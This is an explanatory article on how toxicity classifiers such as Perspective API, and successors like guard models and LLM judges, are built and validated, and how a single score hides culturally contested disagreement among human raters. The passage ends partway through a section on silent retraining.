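# Single toxicity scores and pluralistic human judgement on culturally contested content

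## What are toxicity scores, and what makes content culturally contested?

A toxicity score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that an automated classifier gives a text to indicate how rude, hostile or harmful it is. The classifier learns from example texts. Several people, called raters, judge whether each one is toxic or how toxic it is, and the developers usually combine their answers into one "gold label" by taking the majority vote or the mean. Whoever uses the classifier then picks a threshold, such as 0.7, and treats every text that scores above it as toxic.

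Merging raters' judgements into a single score does little harm when the raters agree, as they mostly do about a death threat. But some people will find a joke about a religion contemptuous while others find it harmless, and they may still disagree after hearing each other out because their values or social norms differ. Content like this is contested, and it is culturally contested when people's judgements differ by community or culture.

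Comment moderation is the most familiar use of the scores. A news site can warn commenters before they post, send high-scoring comments to a human moderator, or let readers hide them. Researchers also use the scores for other purposes. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, is closing at the end of 2026. Fifty of the papers used it to measure the tone of online discussion, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to test the models, mostly by scoring what they wrote. Another 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers.

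Chatbot developers have added guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) say in *PLURIHARMS* that developers mostly apply such guardrails to the user's prompt.

The effects of a wrong toxicity score depend on how the score is used. A commenter whose post disappears can at least complain, but when a filter drops text from a corpus before a model is trained, the people who wrote it will probably never know.

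### Toxicity, offensiveness, hate speech and harm

Writers on the subject often use "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive" as if they were interchangeable. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna et al., 2020) compared public datasets and found that they defined equivalent concepts in so many different ways that most of the datasets were incompatible. It also found that the performance of a single toxicity classifier varied with the dataset and the category.

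The most widely used definition of toxicity, in Perspective API's *How it Works*, covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion. It doesn't specify who would leave. Hartmann and colleagues object that the same comment can repel some readers and engage others, and that the definition therefore treats an effect that depends on the reader as a property of the text.

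Offensiveness depends on how people react to what they read. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) trace that reaction to a person's moral judgements and the norms of their society. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate comments on a five-point scale. Half the raters saw a definition of "extremely offensive" language, and the rest relied on their own sense of the term.

Hate speech depends mainly on its target. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* describes it as attacking, pejorative or discriminatory language about a person or group because of who they are, for example their religion, ethnicity or gender. International human rights law has no universal definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that some people deny the concept is coherent. Toxicity and hate speech can each occur without the other. An insult about somebody's driving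 may be toxic without being hateful, while a courteous essay arguing that an ethnic group should lose the vote is hateful even though it contains no rude words.

Harm is about consequences, and philosophers who write on free speech have long treated the case for restricting harmful speech separately from the case for restricting speech that only offends. In AI safety, even a polite prompt can be dangerous. One prompt in the study by Li and colleagues asks which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. It insults nobody, yet it was among the prompts that divided their raters most. A low toxicity score is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests, found that 79% of them reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate, and warned that halving a toxicity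 score may not halve the harm.

### An invented example

Suppose someone posts a satirical remark mocking a religious teaching, and 20% of group A and 70% of group B call it toxic.

If the two groups supply equal numbers of raters, 45% of all raters call the remark toxic, and a majority vote makes the gold label "not toxic". If group B supplies more than 60% of the raters, the label changes to "toxic", even though nobody has changed their mind. Developers can instead keep a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. A soft label of 45% shows that people disagree, but not that the disagreement lies largely between two groups.

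The choice of concept matters here too. The United Nations' description of hate speech explicitly excludes statements about tenets of faith, so a remark that mocks only a religious teaching is not hate speech under that description, no matter how many people in group B would leave the discussion because of it.

### Why raters disagree

Raters can split on a text because some of them made mistakes, because the text is ambiguous, or because they understand it the same way but hold different values. Only the last of these makes content contested.

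Raters make mistakes often enough to matter, because they get tired, misread, or go by keywords. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that raters contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses two sentences to illustrate the difference between disagreement that comes from ambiguity and disagreement that comes from values. In "I will take this bitch out", the noun may be a slur or may refer to a dog, and a little context would settle which. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether a generation counts as a target of hate speech, and more context won't resolve that. Reclaimed slurs are ambiguous at first because readers need to know who is speaking, but readers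 who know may still disagree.

In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) took 2,574 English tweets on which five crowd workers had disagreed about offensiveness, and had a linguist assign a likely reason for each disagreement. The linguist attributed 1,699 cases (66%) to the raters' own attitudes, 503 to ambiguity, 360 to missing information, and only 12 to carelessness.

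These figures are uncertain. The dataset's creators had already screened out careless workers. About 40% of the tweets fitted more than one category, but the counts include only the first. Nobody knew who the crowd workers were, so the linguist inferred personal bias from the topic of the tweet. A second linguist labelled 200 of the tweets and agreed moderately with the first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

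Asking the raters themselves gives more mixed results. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, raters reviewed and explained their disagreements. They initially gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They called most of the remaining disagreements subjective, but usually meant that they had interpreted the comment differently, which is closer to ambiguity than to a clash of values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that raters in another dataset, HateXplain, often highlighted the same words as their evidence and still chose different labels. So the word "subjective" in a paper does not by itself establish that the content was contested.

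Researchers have some ways to separate the causes of disagreement. Davani and colleagues included five plainly inoffensive items among the comments, removed anyone who misjudged even one, and let raters answer "I do not understand this message". Another method is to show the same person the same text twice, on the theory that people are less likely to repeat a mistake than a judgement they firmly hold. Such repeat checks are very rare. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported one.

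Misjudging why raters disagree has practical consequences. Retraining raters can reduce mistakes but will not fix an unclear text or unclear instructions. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated low agreement as rater error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, even though the task was more likely at fault.

In the invented example, some of the 70% of group B who objected may have mistaken the satire for a sincere attack. The remark would be merely ambiguous if only 20% still objected after the joke was explained, but contested if 60% did.

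### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

The meaning of a toxicity label depends heavily on what raters are asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views. The result resembles a very detailed opinion survey, which is what a researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs. In prescriptive annotation, raters set their own views aside and apply a written rule, as a platform needs them to do when it has to enforce its content policy.

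Their experiment shows how much instructions can affect agreement between raters. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters, was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the control group.

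Raters in the control group, who were given a short definition, agreed with each other no more than raters who were asked for their personal feelings, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. The experiment was small and used one set of posts, but the result is awkward for existing datasets because many of them rely on brief definitions. Röttger and colleagues argue that such data is neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of any one standard.

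A descriptive dataset can represent a population only if dozens or even hundreds of people from that population rate each text, which few projects can afford. Disagreement among its raters is also hard to interpret, because mistakes and sincere differences of opinion look the same in the data. Prescriptive annotation makes the standard visible, so outsiders can challenge it, and disagreement becomes a useful sign that a rater has made a mistake or the rule has a gap. But whoever writes the rule decides whose belief it contains.

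High agreement among raters who follow a rule is not evidence that the rule is good. If a policy exempts criticism of religious teachings, raters who follow it might unanimously pass the satirical remark. The 70% of group B who found the remark offensive would be just as offended, but the ratings would not record it.

### Three forms of pluralism

A pluralistic judgement keeps, reports or chooses among the judgements of different people or groups. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways an AI system could do this. The paper focuses mainly on language models, but its definitions are intended to apply to other systems too.

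Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time. For the satirical remark, such a system would explain that many readers see ordinary satire and many others see contempt for believers. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. Whoever builds the system must decide how many people make a significant swath, and a careless choice produces false balance between a serious view and a fringe one. Overton pluralism also suits a chatbot better than a classifier that returns one number, because it needs room for an explanation.

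A steerable system answers faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified. It calls the remark toxic when asked to judge as group B would, but not when asked to judge as group A would. This risks stereotyping, because "group B's view" leaves out the 30% of group B who do not find the remark toxic. Faithfulness is also harder to test than it may appear. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a change in the answer when the stated perspective changes does not show that the answer represents that perspective faithfully.

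Distributional pluralism asks the system to give each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. In symbols,

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x* for group *g*, and the right side is the share of people in that group who give it. For the remark, the model should put the probability of "toxic" at 0.20 for group A and 0.70 for group B. Someone must first decide which population counts. The human shares are themselves only estimates: if 50 randomly chosen members of group B had produced the 70%, the usual 95% margin of error would run from about 57% to 83%. And a faithful copy of a population's opinions includes its harmful ones.

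### Measuring a classifier against people

Developers test a classifier by comparing its output with human answers, using a few common measures. The false positive rate is the share of texts with a non-toxic gold label that the classifier flags as toxic. The false negative rate is the share of texts with a toxic gold label that it fails to flag. Raising the threshold generally lowers the false positive rate and increases the false negative rate. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. It does not depend on any one threshold, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect classifier. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, and lower is better.

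All of these depend on which raters' answers are used for comparison. With equal numbers of raters from both groups, the satirical remark has the gold label "not toxic", so a classifier that flags it commits a false positive, even though most of group B would agree with the flag. A score of 0.45 would match the pooled share exactly but differ from each group's own share by 0.25.

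## How is a toxicity or harm score built?

Jigsaw published far more about Perspective API than most companies publish about their moderation tools, so outsiders can follow a score from the first definition to the number a website receives. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs much of the history from interviews, documentation and code. It traces the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The meeting convinced the developers that abuse drives people out of conversations and that human moderators could not read comments fast enough to stop it. That is why Jigsaw's definition of toxicity refers to people leaving a discussion.

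### The rating question

Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments, including some from Wikipedia discussion pages. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw tested the workers on examples with known answers, then had at least ten of them judge each comment. Raters could choose "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic" (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*).

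Jigsaw's published definition says a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave. The instructions that Rieder and Skop found instead cover comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that either condition is enough under this wording, so Jigsaw trained the model on labels that do not match the definition it gave users. A cheerful comment full of swear words would count as toxic even if it drove nobody away. A polite comment that revealed the ending of a film might also count, because it could make someone leave.

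The mismatch may not affect all of the data. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) reproduces the definitions given to raters of Civil Comments, a dataset of news comments that Jigsaw labelled. Under those definitions, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion".

The wording also determines whose reaction raters judge. They predict other people's reactions when asked whether a comment would make "a user" leave, and report their own when asked whether it would make "you" leave. Someone who enjoyed the invented example's satirical remark about a religious teaching, but expected believers to leave, could reasonably answer "toxic" to the first question and "not toxic" to the second.

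### From votes to a training label

The Civil Comments dataset turns raters' votes into a toxicity score. The comments come from a commenting tool that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When the tool shut down, its makers released the archive, and Jigsaw added toxicity labels, according to TensorFlow's description of the dataset. Borkan and colleagues counted 1.8 million comments, 8% of them toxic. Almost 9,000 people rated the comments, typically three to ten per comment, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

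Each comment's label is the fraction of its raters who called it toxic. Suppose one rater out of ten chooses "very toxic", three choose "toxic", two choose "hard to say" and four choose "not toxic". The label is 0.4, because a "very toxic" vote counts the same as a "toxic" one, and a "hard to say" vote counts the same as a "not toxic" one.

Many users of the data then convert the fraction into a yes-or-no label. Yue treats a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. In the part of Civil Comments that Yue analysed, 66% of the comments had only four raters, so the treatment of ties matters a lot. If 45% of all potential raters would call the satirical remark toxic, four raters drawn at random will give it a "toxic" label about 61% of the time when a tie counts as toxic, but only about 24% of the time when at least three votes are needed.

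### The model

During training, the model scores each comment and a formula penalises it for being far from the label. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, used a standard penalty called cross-entropy. For one comment it is

$$L = -\left[\,y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\right],$$

where *y* is the label and *s* is the model's score. For any given label the penalty is smallest when *s* equals *y*. If the labels are fractions, the model learns to predict fractions. If they are yes-or-no labels, it learns how often similar comments received a "yes". With four raters and ties counted as toxic, the best possible score for the satirical remark would be 0.45 in the first case and 0.61 in the second, although the same people would have read the same words.

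The earliest version looked at which words a comment contained and ignored their order. Jigsaw later represented each word as a list of numbers that captures some of its meaning, and fed these lists into a neural network. The system that Lees and colleagues describe takes in raw bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that it can handle misspellings, emoji and comments that mix languages. They first trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, using text drawn half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages and half from the web. They then trained it on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. Many were comments that websites had sent to Perspective and that Jigsaw had translated into other languages before human raters labelled them.

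In December 2021 this model served only the ten languages that Jigsaw was then adding. Older models still scored the other languages, including English, though Jigsaw planned to replace those models. "Perspective API" was therefore a set of classifiers, and English and Korean scores could come from systems with different designs.

Jigsaw's staff, as well as the raters, shaped the scores. After critics showed in 2017 that comments containing words such as "gay" or "black" often scored high, Jigsaw drew up a list of 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as examples of non-toxic text. This was a sensible repair, but staff had to decide which identities to include on the list.

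### Six more attributes

Toxicity is the main score. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists six others: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. Severe toxicity comes from the same four-answer question as toxicity but focuses on the "very toxic" votes. For the other five, raters answered a yes-or-no question about whether a comment had the property.

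Hartmann and colleagues criticize Jigsaw for giving each attribute only a one-sentence definition and for not explaining how the attributes relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete. They say researchers mostly used only the toxicity score.

Jigsaw built another set of models from 16 million comments that moderators at *The New York Times* had accepted or rejected. The moderators had tagged rejected comments with reasons, and these became attributes such as "inflammatory", "incoherent" and "unsubstantial". An overall score, "likely to reject", estimated whether the paper's moderators would reject a comment. Rieder and Skop learned that other news outlets also used this score, so those outlets were partly applying the moderation standards of one American newspaper.

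### What a score of 0.7 means

Perspective's makers described the score in several ways. According to documentation quoted by a GitHub user, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Google's 2020 specification for programmers calls the same kind of score a "level of confidence in the attribute label". An early page by Conversation AI, the Jigsaw team behind the tool, describes it as a measure of similarity to comments that people had called toxic. These are different quantities, since a model could be very confident that people would split evenly on a comment.

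Hartmann and colleagues reject the first reading. They cite technical documentation from 2017 according to which Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. On real sites toxic comments are much rarer, and that changes what a score implies. If the scores were accurate probabilities on the balanced dataset, Bayes' rule would convert them for another site:

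$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

Here *s* is the score, *b* is the share of the site's comments that are toxic, and *q* is the probability that the scored comment is toxic. With a score of 0.7 and the 8% share found in Civil Comments, *q* is about 17%, far below 70%. A comment would need a score of 0.92 to have a 50% chance of being toxic. These figures are idealised because the calculation assumes that toxic comments on the site resemble those in the balanced dataset.

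Even after this correction, *q* is the chance that a comment would receive a toxic gold label, not the share of people who would object to it. To estimate that share, Jigsaw would have had to train the model on fractions and skip the balancing step. The estimate would still describe only people like the raters Jigsaw hired, and Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw did not document who those raters were.

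Rieder and Skop stress that toxicity scores express how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't measure severity, and a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled death threat that half the raters miss.

### Missing context and long comments

Google's specification includes optional fields for the article under discussion and the comment being answered. It also has a field to identify the community, because "different communities may have different norms and rules", and mentions exploring separate models for different communities. But Rieder and Skop found that Perspective scored every comment by itself. "Yes, all of them" would get the same score whether the question was who should be invited to a party or who should be deported. The Civil Comments raters had not seen the preceding comment either.

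Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, roughly 85 English words, and that the published documentation did not mention the limit. An insult beyond that limit would not have affected the score.

Comments in some languages may have been cut off even sooner. Lees and colleagues trained their model on pieces of text of at most 512 bytes. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Hindi character three. If the public service kept the same limit, it would have cut off Russian comments after about 250 characters and Hindi ones after about 170.

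### Choosing a threshold

Jigsaw let each website decide what to do with the scores. Its Moderator tool let staff use sliders to act on groups of comments with similar scores. Tune, a browser extension, gave readers a dial for hiding comments on sites such as YouTube and Reddit. The Spanish newspaper *El País* alerted commenters to problems with their comments. Jigsaw advised against using scores to remove comments without human involvement or to judge a person's character, but a website could do either.

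Researchers often set the toxicity threshold at 0.7. According to Hartmann and colleagues, many didn't report their threshold, and existing guidance applied to particular datasets and tasks. Jigsaw also retrained its models without announcing every change, so the same threshold could flag different comments from one year to the next.

### Scale and closure

At its largest, Perspective had more than 1,000 partners, covered 18 languages and was used almost two billion times a day, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. The languages include Arabic, Swedish and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Hartmann and colleagues put the peak at 500 million requests a day, but their figure dates from 2021 and use probably grew afterwards. Jigsaw says the service allowed *The New York Times* to triple the number of articles open to comments.

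Perspective shuts down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another system. Because nobody will be able to rescore old texts with Perspective after it closes, Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can still compare new tools with it.

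### Ready-made replacements

Several kinds of tool are taking Perspective's place, and they differ most in who decides what counts as harmful.

| System | Training data | What it returns | Who fixes the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Comments from three Jigsaw competitions | Scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity and its subtypes | Jigsaw, through its rating question |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Data labelled under OpenAI's own categories | A flag and a score for each of 13 categories | OpenAI |
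| Llama Guard | Prompts and responses that Meta's staff labelled (first version) | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the categories violated | Meta, unless the user edits the categories |
| ShieldGemma | Mostly machine-written texts that people labelled | The probability that a text breaks a stated rule | Google, unless the user edits the rule |
| WildGuard | About 87,000 examples, mostly with labels from GPT-4 | Whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused | The Allen Institute for AI, its developer |
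| gpt-oss-safeguard | Tasks that require applying written policies | A verdict, with the model's reasoning | Whoever writes the policy |
| CoPE | The same texts under conflicting policies | Yes or no | Whoever writes the policy |
| LLM judge | No ratings for this particular task | Whatever the prompt requests | Whoever writes the prompt |

Detoxify, an open-source classifier from Unitary, is the most similar to Perspective. Its developers trained it on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers only seven languages. Its documentation warns that it may score profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. A reply in the GitHub discussion describes Detoxify's scores as probabilities, like Perspective's, and suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold.

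Borrowing a threshold in this way is risky because the same score can mean different things even within one family of classifiers. When Yue ran Detoxify on 1.25 million news comments with a threshold of 0.6, it flagged 3.8% of them, half as many as the human raters had called toxic. A second version of Detoxify, trained partly on Civil Comments, flagged 7.0% at the same threshold.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is, like Perspective, a free online service. Users can choose their own thresholds but cannot change the 13 categories. Hartmann and colleagues object that the model behind a name such as "omni-moderation-latest" can change from one month to the next, so researchers who adopt it risk repeating their experience with Perspective. They advise new projects to use downloadable models with clearly marked versions.

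### Guard models

A guard model starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers collect prompts and responses, have people or another model label them as safe or unsafe, and train the model to produce those labels. To classify a conversation, a program inserts it into a template and gives that to the model. Llama Guard's template also lists and defines forbidden categories, and the model completes it with the word "safe" or "unsafe". Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, can classify images as well as text.

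A developer who wants a number can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})}.$$

ShieldGemma works in much the same way, with "Yes" and "No" as the possible answers to whether a text breaks a rule. The result measures how strongly the model favours one answer, although it looks like a Perspective score. If a guard model's rule clearly allows jokes about doctrine, the model might be working correctly when it gives the satirical remark a score of 0.02, even though 45% of people call the remark toxic.

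WildGuard has no such list for the user to edit. Its developers decided what counts as harmful when they built the training data. Most of the labels came from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, rather than from crowd workers' votes as in Perspective.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma give users more choice, because they can rewrite the definitions in the template. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement on Perspective's context-free scores. They add that it leaves the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. A model trained on only one set of definitions may also keep applying them after a user edits the template.

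### Policy-conditioned classifiers

Developers have tried to solve this problem with policy-conditioned classifiers, which they train to apply whatever policy accompanies the text. Zentropi trains its classifier, CoPE, on the same texts paired with policies that require opposite answers. A model that had only memorised which texts are bad would get half of these pairs wrong, so CoPE has to learn to use the policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, which anyone can download and run. It writes out its reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict, so a moderator can check which clause it relied on.

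Two websites might use the same policy-conditioned classifier with different policies. The first site's policy forbids contempt for people because of their religion but explicitly permits mockery of religious teachings. The second's forbids ridicule of any religion's teachings. If the classifier applies both policies correctly, the satirical remark stays up on the first site and comes down on the second.

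Changing the answer from a classifier like Perspective would require a different mix of raters and a newly trained model. With a policy-conditioned classifier, a website's owner can change the answer by editing one sentence of the policy, and the people who object to the remark have no say unless the owner asks them. Such a classifier in effect automates the prescriptive annotation that Röttger and colleagues describe.

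The disagreement has moved from who the raters are to how the rule is worded. As with prescriptive annotation, outsiders can challenge that wording, but only if the website publishes its policy.

Whoever writes the rule does not fully control the result either. Suppose a third site forbids only "contempt for believers". People in groups A and B could agree on that rule and still disagree about whether the satirical remark breaks it. How the classifier applies "contempt" depends on its training. The vaguer the rule, the more the decision depends on the developers and on the people or models that labelled their training examples.

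### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. A researcher prompts a general-purpose language model to classify a comment as toxic or not, or to rate its toxicity from 0 to 100. This is the most flexible of the replacements and the easiest to set up. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses an LLM judge publish the prompt and settings.

Even a published prompt doesn't show what standard the model will apply. Yue gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the same four answer options and definitions as the Civil Comments raters. Haiku flagged 22.3% of the comments as toxic, compared with 7.6% for the raters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged about 27% of a smaller sample. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, leaned towards "toxic" or "very toxic" for 57% of the comments.

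Some of the extra flags fell on comments that addressed someone directly, which the prompt had not told Haiku to penalise. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged a reply recommending that "you" read an awesome article, but passed it when Yue changed the word to "they". All seven language models that Yue tested flagged too many comments that addressed someone directly, and showing Haiku the comment being answered did not fix the problem.

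## How are the scores validated, and what does agreement with human labels show?

Yue could count Haiku's mistaken flags because Civil Comments comes with human labels. Developers usually validate toxicity classifiers against human labels too. They hold out part of the labelled data before training, then run the finished classifier on those texts and compare its answers with the gold labels.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of texts on which the classifier matches the gold label. It is a poor guide here because only about 8% of Civil Comments are toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 92% of the time. Yue's figures imply that Haiku matches the gold label on about 80% of comments, which makes it less accurate than that program. Cohen's kappa ranks the two more sensibly, with about 0.25 for Haiku and 0 for the program. But *Performance metrics in machine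 learning* (2026) cites a finding by Feinstein and Cicchetti that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other.

Many developers therefore report precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that have a toxic gold label, and recall is the share of texts with a toxic gold label that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines the two:

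$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and is low whenever either of them is low.

### The limit that disagreement sets

Even if a classifier reproduces every gold label in this test, people may still often disagree with it. Suppose 60 raters from group A and 40 from group B judge the satirical remark, and 12 from group A (20%) and 28 from group B (70%) call it toxic. The gold label is then "not toxic", by 60 votes to 40. A classifier that answers "not toxic" is marked correct, although it contradicts 40 of the 100 raters, including most of group B. Answering "toxic" would contradict 60, so more training data cannot bring the number below 40 as long as the classifier has to give everyone the same answer.

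### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) worked out how much this matters in practice in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. Classifiers at the time did very well on Jigsaw's data. Gordon told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that some people therefore thought they could use the classifiers as "a sort of black box to test for toxicity", but users kept complaining about the decisions.

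Raters contradict themselves, so comparing the classifier with each rater separately would unfairly count their slips as classifier errors. Gordon and colleagues therefore use a four-step method to estimate each rater's "primary label", the answer that the person would give most often if they judged the same text attentively many times with no memory of earlier answers.

The first is to estimate how often raters slip. Jigsaw's data happens to contain 100,696 repeat ratings, in which the same person judged the same comment again. If a rater departs from their primary label with probability *p*, two of their answers will differ whenever exactly one of them is a slip. The rate of self-contradiction *r* is then

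$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

People contradict themselves more often on borderline comments than on clear ones, so Gordon and colleagues calculated the slip rate separately for 20 bands of comments. In the band that includes six-to-four splits among raters, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives a slip rate of about 18%.

The second step removes the slips. When six of ten raters call a comment toxic, the method treats 54% of the ratings as stable "toxic" answers, 28% as stable "not toxic" answers and 18% as slips. Without the slips, the split is about 65 to 35. The satirical remark has the opposite split, with 40 of 100 raters calling it toxic. If its raters wavered equally often, about 35 would still call it toxic on reflection, and the best single label, "not toxic", would contradict them.

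Next, the method builds a new test set by drawing several labels for each comment from the corrected split (Gordon and colleagues drew ten). Finally, it calculates the usual measures by comparing the classifier's one answer for each comment with all the labels drawn for that comment.

Gordon and colleagues began with an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority's answer. It would score a perfect 1.0 on the standard test, but against individual people's judgements its ROC AUC was 0.73, its precision 0.77 and its recall 0.49. That recall means that about half of all the stable "toxic" judgements came from people whom the majority outvoted. The ROC AUC of a real model, built to a popular design from Jigsaw's competition, fell from 0.97 on the standard test to 0.73 against individual judgements. Gordon and colleagues summarise the result as a drop from 0.95, the best published ROC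 AUC on the task, to 0.73.

The same correction barely changed the results on tasks where people mostly agree. An ideal classifier scored 99.7% for choosing which sense of a word a sentence uses and 91% for sorting everyday images into ten categories, but only 63% for judging the credibility of news articles about climate.

These results date from 2021, but a better model would not have raised the ideal classifier's score, which depends only on the raters. That score is a less strict limit than Gordon and colleagues suggest, because their ideal classifier could only answer yes or no, whereas ROC AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object could score above 0.73. The limit does apply when a website has to decide whether a comment stays up.

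The ideal classifier's ROC AUC also depends on how one estimates raters' slips. It was 0.70 with no correction for them, and 0.81 with an alternative method that predicts each rater's answers from those of similar raters. To check the correction, Gordon and colleagues used a small set of comments that the same people had rated at least three times, and treated each person's most frequent answer as the truth. The correction closed about a third of the gap in ROC AUC between the raw ratings and that standard.

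The method cannot show why people disagree. A rater who misreads a piece of satire every time has a stable primary label, as does one who understands it and objects. The method also counts every rater equally, and Gordon and colleagues warn that the easiest way to raise the adjusted score is to match the largest group's labels.

### What the labels measure

Matching individual raters is only useful if the raters answered the right question. Social scientists ask for evidence of construct validity, meaning that an instrument captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers and concluded that Perspective never had such evidence for the central role researchers gave it.

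Many studies tested Perspective by comparing its scores with human labels. Some used labels for hate speech or offensive language, which showed only how closely the scores tracked a different concept. Others used labels for toxicity, but those labels usually came from the same rating scheme as Perspective's own training data. Good agreement with them showed that Perspective had learned the scheme, but didn't show whether the scheme was any good.

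Hartmann and colleagues have some evidence for their objection that toxic comments do not drive everyone away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there. This doesn't refute Jigsaw's definition, though, because scrolling through a feed differs from staying in a discussion.

Perspective could perform very poorly when researchers used it for purposes other than its original one. Hartmann and colleagues report a 2025 study by Gervais and colleagues that compared its scores with human judgements of incivility in congressional tweets. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. A classifier would get that score if, for example, two thirds of its flags were wrong and it missed two thirds of the uncivil tweets. Incivility and toxicity are different concepts, so the result is little evidence of how well Perspective measured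 toxicity, but it is a serious problem for anyone who used the scores to measure incivility. Perspective also did badly at detecting hate speech in real-world tests, although it beat the models that academics had built for that task.

Researchers still use Perspective to score political speech. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) applied it to posts and replies on X from the 2024 US presidential election to study whether partisans are more toxic among themselves or towards their opponents.

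### Silent retraining

Jigsaw had good reason to keep retraining Perspective, since slurs and coded language change, but it didn't number the versions or announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) showed how this affected published results.

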